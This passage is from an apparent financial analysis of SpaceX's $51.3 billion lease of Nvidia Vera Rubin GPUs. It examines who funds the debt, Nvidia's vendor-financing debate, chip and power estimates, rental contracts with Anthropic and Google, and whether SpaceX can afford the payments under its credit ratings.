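Fund managers have another motive, because they earn fees on the money they invest and need somewhere to put it. One large deal takes far fewer negotiations than lending $100 million to each of 440 companies. According to Miller, some private-credit lenders consider data centre finance a "once-in-a-career investment opportunity", though their enthusiasm isn't evidence that the loans are safe. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said clients had serious doubts about how the deal would go, since some had lost money on SpaceX's earlier bonds, 财联社 reported.

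It's harder to say whose savings are ultimately at risk. BlackRock, KKR and Goldman's investment arm manage money for pension funds, insurers and individuals, among others, but their public commitments don't show which clients' money is involved. Apollo owns Athene, a large American seller of annuities, so Athene is an obvious candidate to hold some of Saturn's notes, though no published account of the sale lists it as a buyer.

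The best evidence that ordinary savers may own some of the debt behind SpaceX's chips comes from the Valor deal. State Street published a summary of that deal's notes, apparently for investors in one of its exchange-traded funds. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in such a fund, so if it holds the notes, some savers already own a little of the debt, probably without thinking of it that way. Something similar could happen with Saturn's notes, and it would be even more likely because there are many more of them to sell.

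### Nvidia as seller, shareholder and financing partner

Nvidia makes the chips, so it gets most of the money that Saturn raises. The $51.3 billion also covers related equipment, some of which may come from other suppliers. Saturn pays for each batch around the time of delivery. After that, Saturn's lenders bear the risk that SpaceX doesn't pay, unless Nvidia has agreed to share it.

Nvidia is also a SpaceX shareholder, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out. Its stake probably comes from its investment in xAI, which SpaceX later acquired. Nvidia benefits when SpaceX buys its chips and, as a shareholder, also benefits if the chips make SpaceX more valuable. But owning shares doesn't oblige Nvidia to pay SpaceX's rent. If SpaceX went bankrupt, Nvidia's shares would rank behind all of SpaceX's debts, including the lease.

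In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan for financial firms to provide more than $500 billion for AI data centres. The partners include BlackRock, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion*), as well as Apollo (Campbell, *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*). Six investment firms are taking part, and the aim is to offer long-term funding at attractive rates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia teams up with financial giants to create $500 billion AI infrastructure*. The $500 billion refers to purchases the partners would finance, not cash they have already set aside.

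Nvidia can reportedly also support the resale value of chips on this platform by up to 25%. A resale guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if used equipment sells for less than an agreed amount. Suppose the 25% refers to the original price, and a lender gets back chips that cost $1 billion. If they sell for only $100 million, Nvidia pays the lender another $150 million. If they sell for $300 million, it pays nothing. (The support could also work differently, for example as a share of the lender's loss.)

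This kind of promise is most useful when a customer rents chips for two or three years and then returns them. The owner must then recover part of its money by selling or renting out the used chips, and nobody knows what they will be worth. SpaceX's rent repays the full financed cost, so Saturn would need a resale guarantee only if SpaceX stopped paying.

Even then, a guarantee of 25% of the equipment's original price would cover only part of the unpaid principal if SpaceX defaulted early. After eight of the nineteen quarterly payments, the unpaid principal would be about 49% of that price, so the guarantee would cover roughly half of it. The guarantee would cover all the unpaid principal only after fourteen payments, when the lenders would already have recovered most of their money.

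No published account of the SpaceX deal shows Nvidia supporting it. Miller, describing SpaceX's October filing, and Reuters, reporting the November announcement, mention Nvidia only as the maker of the chips. Miller's omission is informative because he compares the deal with a $36 billion financing of chips for Anthropic and notes that Broadcom, a chip company, backstopped that one, meaning it promised to step in if the main payer failed. He would probably have mentioned a similar promise from Nvidia. Private contracts could still contain some form of support, but a guarantee large enough to matter would have helped sell the notes, so Apollo and Goldman would have had good reason to publicise it.

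Neither Nvidia's plan nor the accounts of Saturn's sale link Saturn to the $500 billion platform. Apollo, Goldman and BlackRock are involved in both, but they are three of the largest firms in finance and would probably take part in a deal of this size anyway. If Saturn were part of the platform, the $44 billion would be about 9% of its total.

### The dispute over suppliers that finance their customers

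Critics worry that Nvidia is funding some of the demand for its own chips. If a supplier lends a customer $1 billion to buy its products, it reports $1 billion of sales, but it has been paid with its own money and is still owed the loan. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and future sales to that customer. Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telecoms equipment, lent heavily in the late 1990s to young phone companies, many of which collapsed soon afterwards. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry similarly argued that true final demand in the AI industry was very small and that suppliers were funding nearly all of their customers.

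Nvidia rejected the comparison that same month in a memo to analysts, saying that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its sales. Nvidia's defenders can also point to the August platform, in which outside firms provide the money and have to decide for themselves whether the customer can repay. Campbell interpreted the $500 billion figure as a signal that Nvidia was moving away from its previous role in financing.

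The main question is who loses money if the customer can't pay. If outside lenders would bear the whole loss, their willingness to lend is some evidence that the demand is real, since they have no reason to pay for Nvidia's sales growth. The evidence is weaker if Nvidia guarantees part of the chips' resale value. Nvidia would then record a full-price sale but might have to give some of the money back later. A guarantee of 25% of the price could cost it up to $250 million on a $1 billion sale. That is much less than Lucent risked when it lent the full price, but across $500 billion of purchases the total could reach $125 billion.

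On the published terms, the SpaceX deal does quite well by this standard, because Nvidia doesn't appear to have guaranteed anything. The borrowing isn't cheap either, and a company that has to pay about 8.28% even if the chips stand idle has a strong reason not to order more than it expects to use.

Nvidia's money can still help pay for its own chips indirectly, through Anthropic. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. SpaceX can use that income to pay rent on Nvidia chips. However, even if Nvidia invested the full $10 billion and Anthropic spent all of it at SpaceX, it would cover only eight months of Anthropic's payments.

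A milder version of the criticism doesn't depend on Nvidia's money, because easy credit can increase orders whoever provides it. By paying 15% upfront, SpaceX can order $51.3 billion of equipment with $7.7 billion in cash. If several AI companies do the same and all overestimate how many customers they will have, Nvidia's sales will be higher than otherwise for a few years, and then lower. The lenders would then bear much of the cost, because Nvidia should have been paid for SpaceX's chips by the middle of 2027, while Saturn's lenders will be waiting for the last of the rent until about 2032.

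## What the chips are for and where they will run

The GPUs in SpaceX's lease are Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the successors to the Blackwell chips SpaceX is installing now. Miller identified them in October. SpaceX's December filing doesn't name the manufacturer, but Musk had told investors in August that SpaceX would build its AI computing platform exclusively on Vera Rubin, according to Fortune (2026). Musk also expected SpaceX to receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. The leased chips should arrive in the first half of that year.

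### What a Vera Rubin pod contains

Rubin is the GPU, and Vera is a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip that prepares data and coordinates the work. Nvidia's main product, the NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in a liquid-cooled rack. The links inside the rack are so fast that software can treat the GPUs almost as one large processor, which is useful because the biggest AI models don't fit in a single GPU's memory.

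A pod connects several of these racks through a slower network. One of Nvidia's designs uses eight racks, or 576 GPUs, but SpaceX hasn't said how big its pods are.

Some of the $51.3 billion may also pay for equipment without GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* describes a plan to install Vera CPUs on their own. In agentic work, a model runs programs, searches the web or uses other software, and much of that runs on CPUs. The lease covers "related equipment", which could include these CPUs, network switches and storage.

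### How many GPUs $51.3 billion buys

SpaceX gave no chip count in its December filing (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo*), and Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its racks. Any estimate of the number of chips therefore has to start from an assumed price per GPU, including that GPU's share of the rack, the network and everything else in the pod.

SpaceX's current spending suggests a low price per GPU. In the October earnings call, Musk said SpaceX was adding about 200,000 GB300s (the latest Blackwell system) a month, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. That is 600,000 in a quarter for which SpaceX forecast $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending, or $58,000 to $67,000 per GPU. This figure is crude because the spending also covers buildings, power equipment and rockets, but leaves out chips that other companies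 buy and lease to SpaceX. Vera Rubin systems probably cost more than GB300s, so $60,000 seems a sensible bottom for the range.

The top of the range comes from a plan Musk described in the same call. SpaceX wants to finish a training cluster with 440,000 Vera Rubin units, presumably GPUs, by the end of June 2027. If the lease covers only this cluster, each GPU costs about $117,000. SpaceX hasn't linked the lease to the cluster, but the chip type and deadline both match.

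The power estimate also needs an assumption about how much power each GPU uses. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of "nameplate compute" on 30 September, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Second Order by TKN defines this measure as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their all-in power. Five days earlier, Musk said that 780,000 GPUs were operating and another 220,000 were about to start. SpaceX's existing GPUs therefore need between 1.7 and 2.2 kilowatts each, depending on how many of those 220,000 the company counted.

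Vera Rubin GPUs should need more than that, since each new generation has drawn more power per chip. The Decoder estimated that SpaceX's computing target could require more than two million Rubin GPUs. In August, SpaceX was targeting 10 GW by the end of 2027 and expected to have about 2 GW of that by the end of 2026. Dividing the remaining 8 GW among two million GPUs gives 4 kilowatts each. The table below uses 2.5 kilowatts per GPU as the low case and 4 as the high case.

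| Assumed price per GPU | Price per 72-GPU rack | GPUs for $51.3 billion | Power at 2.5 kW each | Power at 4 kW each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $4.3 million | 855,000 | 2.1 GW | 3.4 GW |
| $85,000 | $6.1 million | 604,000 | 1.5 GW | 2.4 GW |
| $117,000 | $8.4 million | 438,000 | 1.1 GW | 1.8 GW |

The lease would cover between 440,000 and 855,000 GPUs, which would need 1.1 to 3.4 GW. The middle of the table, about 600,000 GPUs and 2 GW, is a reasonable single guess. Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and more than all the computing capacity SpaceX had at the end of September.

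The estimate depends more on the price than on the power rating, and the price is the weaker assumption. The count could fall outside the range if SpaceX gets a large discount or much of the money goes to networking and CPUs. The estimate also assumes that the lessor buys the full $51.3 billion of equipment.

### The Colossus sites

SpaceX has to provide a data centre for every pod, but hasn't said where the pods will go. Its existing AI computers are in Memphis, Tennessee, at two sites called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

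*SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's account of the company's computing plans, reproduces Musk's count of the chips at each site on 25 September. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are from the generation before Blackwell.

| Site | Chips in operation | Further chips that Musk announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100, 50,000 H200, 30,000 GB200 | None |
| Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200, 440,000 GB300 | 220,000 GB300 in early October, 220,000 in November and possibly 220,000 in late December |

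If all of these arrive on time, SpaceX will have about 1.44 million GPUs by the end of 2026. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives the same total.

Colossus 1, a former Electrolux factory, probably has little room for the leased chips unless SpaceX removes older ones. Colossus 2 came online a few miles away in January 2026. In July Musk announced another building beside it, called Minihard, for 220,000 GB300s. SpaceX is also developing a data centre in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, next to a power plant it is building.

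The Southaven building is the most obvious destination for the leased pods, because it is the only one of these with no announced chips. This is an inference, and SpaceX may have unannounced sites. It would almost certainly need some to meet its wider target. In the October call, Musk said he was fairly confident of adding 10 GW in 2027 to the 2.5 to 3 GW expected by the end of 2026, and that it would be surprising if the total at the end of 2027 were below 13 GW.

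The leased chips would provide a tenth to a third of that increase. Even if the deal goes to plan, SpaceX would still need money and chips for the rest of the 10 GW.

It's hard to know how realistic the target is. SpaceX added 1.1 GW in the year to September, so adding 10 GW in 2027 would mean adding capacity about nine times as fast. For comparison, Heffernan cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has about 1.6 GW running and that Microsoft plans to have about 2.3 GW at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by May 2028. On the other hand, SpaceX built the original Colossus in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. Its forecast for the end of 2026 has also risen since August, from "more than 2 GW" to between 2.5 and 3 GW.

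Powering the leased chips alone would be much easier. SpaceX planned to add between 0.8 and 1.3 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2026. If it keeps up that pace, it will add between 1.6 and 2.6 GW in the first half of 2027, which is enough for most of the cases in the table above. But the leased pods would then take up most of the new capacity, and Musk said SpaceX would continue adding about 200,000 chips a month in 2027.

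### Power, permits and construction

Musk told investors in October that power, cooling and buildings limit the growth of AI computing more than chips do. SpaceX therefore plans to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027, twice what its new GPUs should need. Half of the projects could then be delayed without leaving chips idle.

The power projects that SpaceX has announced around Memphis are far smaller than 20 GW. Heffernan lists four:

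- A gas plant in Southaven with a capacity of 1.2 GW, due by July 2027.
- A joint venture with Solaris, a supplier of mobile power equipment, for 900 megawatts.
- A direct line from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned electricity company, which won approval on 20 August 2026.
- A Tesla Megapack battery that can store 3.3 gigawatt-hours.

The gas plant and the Solaris venture together provide 2.1 GW, which is less than SpaceX expects to have installed by the end of 2026, before any leased chips arrive. Morales links the gas plant to bringing the 2026 systems fully online, so those systems may already need much of its output. The battery could run 2 GW of computers for about an hour and 40 minutes, which helps when demand jumps or another source fails but doesn't replace a power plant. The power line could make a big difference, but the published accounts don't give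 its capacity.

The gas plant should be ready by July 2027, but the leased chips should arrive between January and June. The earliest pods will need another source of electricity unless SpaceX can start up part of the plant early. Rent begins on delivery, so if power is connected late, SpaceX will be paying for chips it cannot run.

SpaceX already has a permit for the Southaven plant, but new gas plants elsewhere would need their own, and the company has faced permit disputes before. In 2024 and 2025, xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis without air permits. It argued that temporary turbines didn't need them, while environmental and civil rights groups argued that the exhaust was illegal and harmed nearby neighbourhoods. A similar dispute at a new site could take longer to settle than the lease allows for deliveries.

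In its report for the September quarter, *Form 10-Q* (2026), SpaceX lists finishing data centres and obtaining enough power, GPUs and other critical components among the things that could turn out differently from its forecasts. This is fairly standard language for such a report, so it doesn't show that SpaceX expects trouble.

Musk announced the $40 billion in a reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that financing pressure and construction delays could leave AI chips idle in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. Musk agreed with the warning, but he evidently thinks SpaceX will avoid the problem because it builds power and cooling faster than its competitors. SpaceX's record in Memphis gives that view some support, but the company has never built several gigawatts of capacity in half a year.

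Chips could also arrive late. Second Order by TKN cites a Taipei Times report of 6 December that Nvidia was re-evaluating certain shipments from Taiwan for compliance with American export rules. SpaceX's data centres are in the United States, so the rules probably aren't aimed at its orders, but a broad review could still delay them.

### What SpaceX will do with the capacity

SpaceX uses its GPUs mainly for training and running its Grok models, running the coding tool it gained by buying Cursor, and renting capacity to other companies. It hasn't published how many GPUs go to each use or publicly committed the leased chips to any of them.

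The available statements suggest that the chips are mostly for Grok. Miller wrote that the leased GPUs would power Grok and support SpaceX's expansion on the ground. In October Musk described the planned 440,000-GPU cluster as a way to make Grok very competitive, and possibly the best model. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, according to the prospectus passage that Willison reproduced.

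Musk also predicted that Grok Bot, an AI agent that a company can use somewhat like a virtual employee, would eventually use most of SpaceX's computing capacity. In October a few trusted business customers had it, and SpaceX expected to offer it widely to businesses within weeks. Musk said it was growing faster than any product he had seen. If his prediction about computing capacity is right, a large share of the leased chips could run Grok Bot instead of training new models.

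Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists the acquisition of Cursor, a coding tool, among the reasons for the growth in SpaceX's AI revenue, alongside Grok and computing leases. A coding tool with many users needs GPUs around the clock to answer their requests, and SpaceX can use the same chips to train models that write code. However, neither the October call nor the lease filings give a number of GPUs for Cursor.

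Rentals are the best-documented use of the chips. Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs and Google about 110,000, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together they had rights to 44% to 56% of the 780,000 to 1 million GPUs that SpaceX had around the end of September. Rentals probably produce a similar share of AI revenue. At the full monthly fee, Anthropic alone would have paid $3.75 billion in the September quarter, about half of the AI segment's revenue.

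SpaceX rents out about half of its GPUs while arranging to lease hundreds of thousands more. One explanation is that Grok didn't need the GPUs it rents out. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the rentals as a way to earn money from unused capacity, and notes that Grok had lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in revenue and capabilities. The older and newer chips also aren't interchangeable. Training a leading model works best on one very large group of identical, closely connected chips, and more than half of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX is in Colossus 1, which consists mostly of older chips. SpaceX can rent those out and keep the new cluster for Grok.

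SpaceX will most likely put the first leased pods into the Grok training cluster and divide the rest between Grok Bot and paying customers according to demand. This is an inference, and SpaceX can change its plans at any time. The lease requires it to pay rent, but the published terms don't restrict how it uses the chips.

### The rental contracts

By mid-October SpaceX had four known computing customers, one of them unnamed.

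| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | End date | Right to leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 | May 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice |
| Google | $920 million | about 110,000 | June 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Not reported | 2029 | Not reported |
| Unnamed | $1.11 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

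**Anthropic.** Sources disagree about how many GPUs Anthropic rents. Bavto (2026) reports that it rents all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 325,000 across the Colossus sites. The larger figure is more convincing because the contract covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic probably rents all of Colossus 1 and about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2.

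Google pays the full fee from October 2026, after lower payments while SpaceX got the GPUs ready, according to the part of the filing reproduced in SmokingJoe's (2026) forum post, *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. SpaceX had to make all the GPUs available by 30 September. If it missed that date, it had a month's grace before Google could cancel or pay less, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files $920 Million‑a‑Month Google GPU Lease Ahead of IPO*. SpaceX attributed part of its growth in the September quarter to the start of new cloud contracts, which suggests that at least some of the capacity was ready.

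**Reflection AI**, a start-up that develops open-source AI models, rents capacity at Colossus 2. techyes' *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026) puts the contract at up to $6.3 billion. That equals 42 monthly payments of $150 million, which fits a term from July 2026 to December 2029. At the prices Anthropic and Google pay per GPU, $150 million a month would rent 18,000 to 39,000 GPUs.

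Heffernan reports that the unnamed customer's payments start on 1 December, and adds up the four contracts to about $41 billion a year. That total may be too high. Bavto reports that SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of cloud business for a six-month period beginning in October. Spread evenly, that is $1.12 billion a month, almost the same as the unnamed customer's fee. If this is the same contract, it may last only six months, leaving about $28 billion a year from the other three customers. It would also end in the spring of 2027, when SpaceX will be receiving the leased chips and looking for ways to use them.

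SpaceX was also in talks in July to supply the Pentagon with computing capacity in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

### Why Google pays twice as much per GPU

An average month has 730 hours, so the price of one GPU for one hour is the monthly fee divided by the number of GPUs and then by 730:

- **Anthropic:** $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 = $5.27
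- **Google:** $920 million ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 = $11.46

Google therefore pays about 2.2 times as much. With the lower count of 220,000 GPUs, Anthropic's price would be $7.78, still about a third below Google's. Both customers pay whether or not they keep the GPUs busy, so their cost per hour of useful work is higher.

The age of the chips is probably the main reason. Most of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, which are much slower than Blackwell chips. SpaceX hasn't said which chips Google gets, but there are exactly 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. (This could be a coincidence, since SpaceX seems to install GPUs there in multiples of 110,000.)

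By a rough calculation, the chips' age could explain the whole difference. If Anthropic pays Google's price of $11.46 an hour for each of its 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, they would cost it $878 million a month. The remaining $372 million would pay for 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, at $2.32 an hour each, which is within the $2 to $3 range that many cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025. The contracts may not work this way, but if they do, Google isn't overpaying relative to Anthropic.

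Other differences may also have affected the prices. Anthropic rents about three times as many GPUs and may have received a volume discount. Google's contract includes CPUs and memory as well as GPUs, and it has a firm delivery deadline, which could justify a higher price. Google also signed a month later, when SpaceX had less capacity left to sell.

Both prices probably include a premium for speed. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge more because customers need the capacity immediately and a new data centre can take years to build.

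SpaceX gives up rental income on the chips it keeps for itself. Renting out 440,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would earn it about $3.7 billion a month at Google's hourly price, or $1.7 billion at Anthropic's average price. The training cluster is a better use of the chips only if Grok is worth at least that much to SpaceX, now or later. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a sudden offer of 440,000 GPUs might well push down rental prices.

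### How long the customers will stay

The 90-day exit means the contracts could end well before their end dates. Anthropic would pay about $45 billion in total by May 2029, but at any time it is committed to only about three more months, or $3.75 billion. Google's exit right begins after 31 December 2026, so it could probably leave around the end of March 2027.

SpaceX has the same right. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could take back the GPUs if Grok suddenly needed them. Customers can use the same clause to leave if they find cheaper capacity elsewhere.

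Anthropic has alternatives to SpaceX. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has announced up to 5 GW of additional capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 GW using Google's own AI chips. Meta has also discussed renting capacity to Anthropic in a deal that Reuters valued at up to $10 billion over two years. This capacity takes time to build, so SpaceX's position is strongest now and will probably weaken as other data centres open.

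SpaceX expects the shortage to last. In August its executives said that demand for AI computing was growing 200% a year while supply grew 20%, according to StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The supply figure looks too low to rely on, because SpaceX alone plans to more than quadruple its capacity in 2027 and other companies are building too.

The existing contracts also don't depend on the leased chips, because Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI signed in the spring and summer of 2026 for capacity that SpaceX already had or was about to install. SpaceX has not announced a customer for the Vera Rubin chips. Even if Anthropic and Google stay until 2029, their contracts will end more than two years before the last rent payments on the chips are due.

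### Orbital data centres

The leased pods will go to data centres on the ground, so SpaceX's plans for computing in orbit have almost no direct bearing on the lease. Miller distinguishes this buildout from those plans.

SpaceX also intends to use different hardware in space. Its planned computing satellite, Starmind, would carry a version of the NVL72 optimised for orbit, according to Tom's Hardware. In the October call, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company would begin launching Starmind satellites in 2027. The leased chips arrive the same year, so the two projects are easy to confuse. But the lessor would have good reason to object if SpaceX wanted to launch the leased chips into orbit, because it could not repossess them after a default.

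Terafab, SpaceX's planned chip factory project, will also come too late to affect these deliveries. Heffernan reports that Terafab's main plant should start volume production in mid-2030. By then SpaceX will have paid for more than half of the leased equipment.

If orbital computing became cheap before the last lease schedules end in about 2032, rental prices for computing on the ground might fall while SpaceX's rent stayed the same. For this to happen, Starship would have to launch computers cheaply and in very large numbers, and the satellites would have to work reliably without repairs. As of October 2026, SpaceX had not yet recovered both stages of a Starship after an orbital flight. Competition from other data centres on the ground is a much nearer risk.

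## Whether SpaceX can afford the payments

Once all the leased chips have arrived, SpaceX will owe about $3.2 billion a quarter. Its earnings in the three months to 30 September 2026 were more than twice that. But its capital spending (on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets) exceeded its revenue for the quarter by $5 billion, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) pointed out. SpaceX can afford the lease by itself, but it is much harder to say whether it can afford the lease along with everything else it wants to build.

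### What SpaceX earns and spends

SpaceX's revenue almost doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The table's second-quarter results come from the brokerage XTB and Fortune (2026), and its third-quarter results come from Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
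| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Net income | -0.5 | 4.4 |
| Capital spending | 18.4 | 19.6 |

EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Lenders use it because it leaves out depreciation, the gradual write-off of equipment, which isn't a cash payment. "Adjusted" EBITDA also leaves out some other costs, typically including pay in shares.

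Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates after interest, tax and any delays in customers' payments. SpaceX's was $1.05 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to its adjusted EBITDA of $1.13 billion. Adjusted EBITDA is therefore a usable estimate of SpaceX's operating cash flow, although one large customer paying early or late could make the two differ more in any given quarter.

On that basis, SpaceX's operations fell about $10.8 billion short of covering its capital spending in the third quarter. The company forecasts capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter. If EBITDA stays at $8.8 billion, the shortfall will grow to between $26 billion and $31 billion. SpaceX's capital spending for all of 2025 was $20.7 billion, the sum of the segment figures that Tunguz took from the prospectus.

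Most of the money goes to AI. In the second quarter the AI segment accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion.

SpaceX can run these deficits for now because it raised so much in June. It had $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. It also had $38.6 billion in short-term securities that it could sell quickly, for a total of $89.9 billion. Separately, it had a $5 billion credit line. Its debt was $38.0 billion, including about $12.9 billion from the Valor leases.

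SpaceX told investors it had enough liquidity for at least the next 12 months. It counted "other financing activities" among the sources of that money, so its assurance was based partly on the expectation that it could raise more.

### The rent compared with revenue and earnings

The $3.2 billion lease payment equals 42% of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue, 22% of SpaceX's total revenue and 36% of its adjusted EBITDA.

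The EBITDA comparison is the most useful of the three, but SpaceX will probably record the cost of the lease as depreciation and interest, both of which EBITDA excludes. Its EBITDA would then include what the leased chips earn but not the rent, so anyone judging the company by EBITDA would have to subtract the rent separately.

SpaceX must also repay about $2.2 billion of the Valor debt within a year, or $0.5 billion a quarter. Interest on its other borrowing, including the Valor debt, adds roughly $0.7 billion a quarter, assuming that the Valor debt costs 9.81% a year and the rest costs 6.03%, the rate on SpaceX's June notes. Total debt payments would then be about $4.4 billion a quarter, half of third-quarter EBITDA.

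These comparisons set rent that starts in 2027 against income from 2026, so they leave out any income from the new chips. To cover the rent, each GPU would have to earn $2.43 for every hour of the quarter if the lease covers 600,000 GPUs, $3.32 if it covers 440,000, and $1.71 if it covers 855,000. Anthropic pays SpaceX an average of about $5.27 an hour per GPU, for mostly older chips, and Google pays about $11.46.

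SpaceX therefore has a fairly large margin at today's prices. With 600,000 chips rented out only half the time, it would need to charge $4.87 per chip for each rented hour to cover the payments, still less than Anthropic pays. That figure excludes power, buildings and staff, and chips that SpaceX keeps for training Grok bring in no rental income.

The margin is likely to shrink as the chips age. SpaceX's payments fall by about 27% between the first quarter and the last, which lowers the break-even price for 600,000 GPUs from $2.43 an hour to $1.78. Rental prices for a five-year-old chip could easily fall further than that, especially if newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

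### If the largest customer leaves

Anthropic is the first customer to exclude from the calculation, because it pays the largest published fee, $3.75 billion a quarter, and can cancel on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX may be more exposed to Anthropic than their published contract suggests. *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that one customer provided 35% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That comes to $5.1 billion, probably from Anthropic. In the second quarter, SpaceX reported that a "Customer B" provided 19.5% of revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took this customer to be Anthropic too. If the third-quarter customer is Anthropic, it either pays SpaceX for something beyond the published contract or rents more capacity than SpaceX has announced. The table shows both amounts.

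| Per quarter | Third quarter as reported | Without $3.75 billion | Without $5.1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue | $7.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Lease payment as a share of AI revenue | 42% | 84% | 130% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $8.8 billion | $5.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| EBITDA divided by the lease payment | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| EBITDA divided by all debt payments | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

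If SpaceX lost a customer paying $5.1 billion, its earnings would still cover the chip lease but would no longer cover all its debt payments. It would have to use its cash or borrow, even if it stopped building.

The table somewhat overstates the drop in EBITDA, because it includes no savings when a customer leaves. Between the second and third quarters, SpaceX's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its EBITDA by $5.3 billion, or about 78 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If EBITDA falls by the same amount for each dollar of revenue lost, it drops to $4.8 billion in the worst case, just enough to pay all the debts.

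SpaceX would also get the GPUs back, and it could rent them to someone else or use them for Grok. How quickly it found a new customer would depend on why Anthropic left. If Anthropic had finished its own data centres while computing power was still scarce, SpaceX could probably find another customer within months. If Anthropic left because computing power had become cheap, SpaceX would have to accept a lower price for both the returned GPUs and the leased ones. In that case, the break-even prices above would matter much more than any single contract.

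Musk argued that SpaceX could also use revenue from Starlink and launches. Those businesses brought in $7.0 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the lease payment, but they also have large costs. Starlink, SpaceX's only profitable segment in the second quarter, made an operating profit of $1.7 billion that quarter, according to The Next Web. That would cover the first quarter's interest on the lease, about $0.9 billion, but only about a third of that quarter's principal. Starlink's cash earnings are higher than its operating profit, which subtracts depreciation, but it needs regular spending on new satellites, and its capital spending was $4.2 billion in 2025.

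Musk is right that SpaceX is safer than a company that only rents out GPUs, but Starlink at its current size probably couldn't cover all the lease payments.

### What the credit ratings rest on

All three large rating agencies consider SpaceX investment grade. Moody's rates it Baa1 and Fitch rates it BBB+, both two steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates it BBB, one step above the lowest. All three outlooks were stable in early October, according to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter, which also lists the limits on SpaceX's leverage (its debt divided by a year's EBITDA).

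| Agency | Rating | Leverage it expects | What could change the rating or trigger action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P | BBB | Below 2.0x | SpaceX has committed to issue shares if leverage approaches 3x |
| Fitch | BBB+ | About 1.7x in 2026 and 1.9x in 2027 | Possible downgrade if leverage stays above 2.5x |
| Moody's | Baa1 | No figure in the coverage of its rating | Governance, and whether AI earnings grow as forecast |

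The most detailed forecast comes from S&P, which in June expected SpaceX's cash flow to stay negative until 2030 and its borrowings to reach $132 billion in 2028 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). For leverage to stay below 2.0x with that much debt, EBITDA in 2028 has to exceed $66 billion. SpaceX's third-quarter pace is $35 billion a year, so S&P's rating assumes that earnings will almost double in about two years. Naveen Sarma, S&P's main analyst for SpaceX, described the rating debate as unusually complicated.

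S&P also counts on SpaceX being able to cut its spending. S&P's August forecast includes $495 billion of capital spending from 2026 to 2028, and the agency considers about half of that discretionary. Fitch expected "deeply negative" free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) but called it elective, according to *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*. One of Fitch's conditions for an upgrade is that SpaceX be willing to cut investment to protect its credit.

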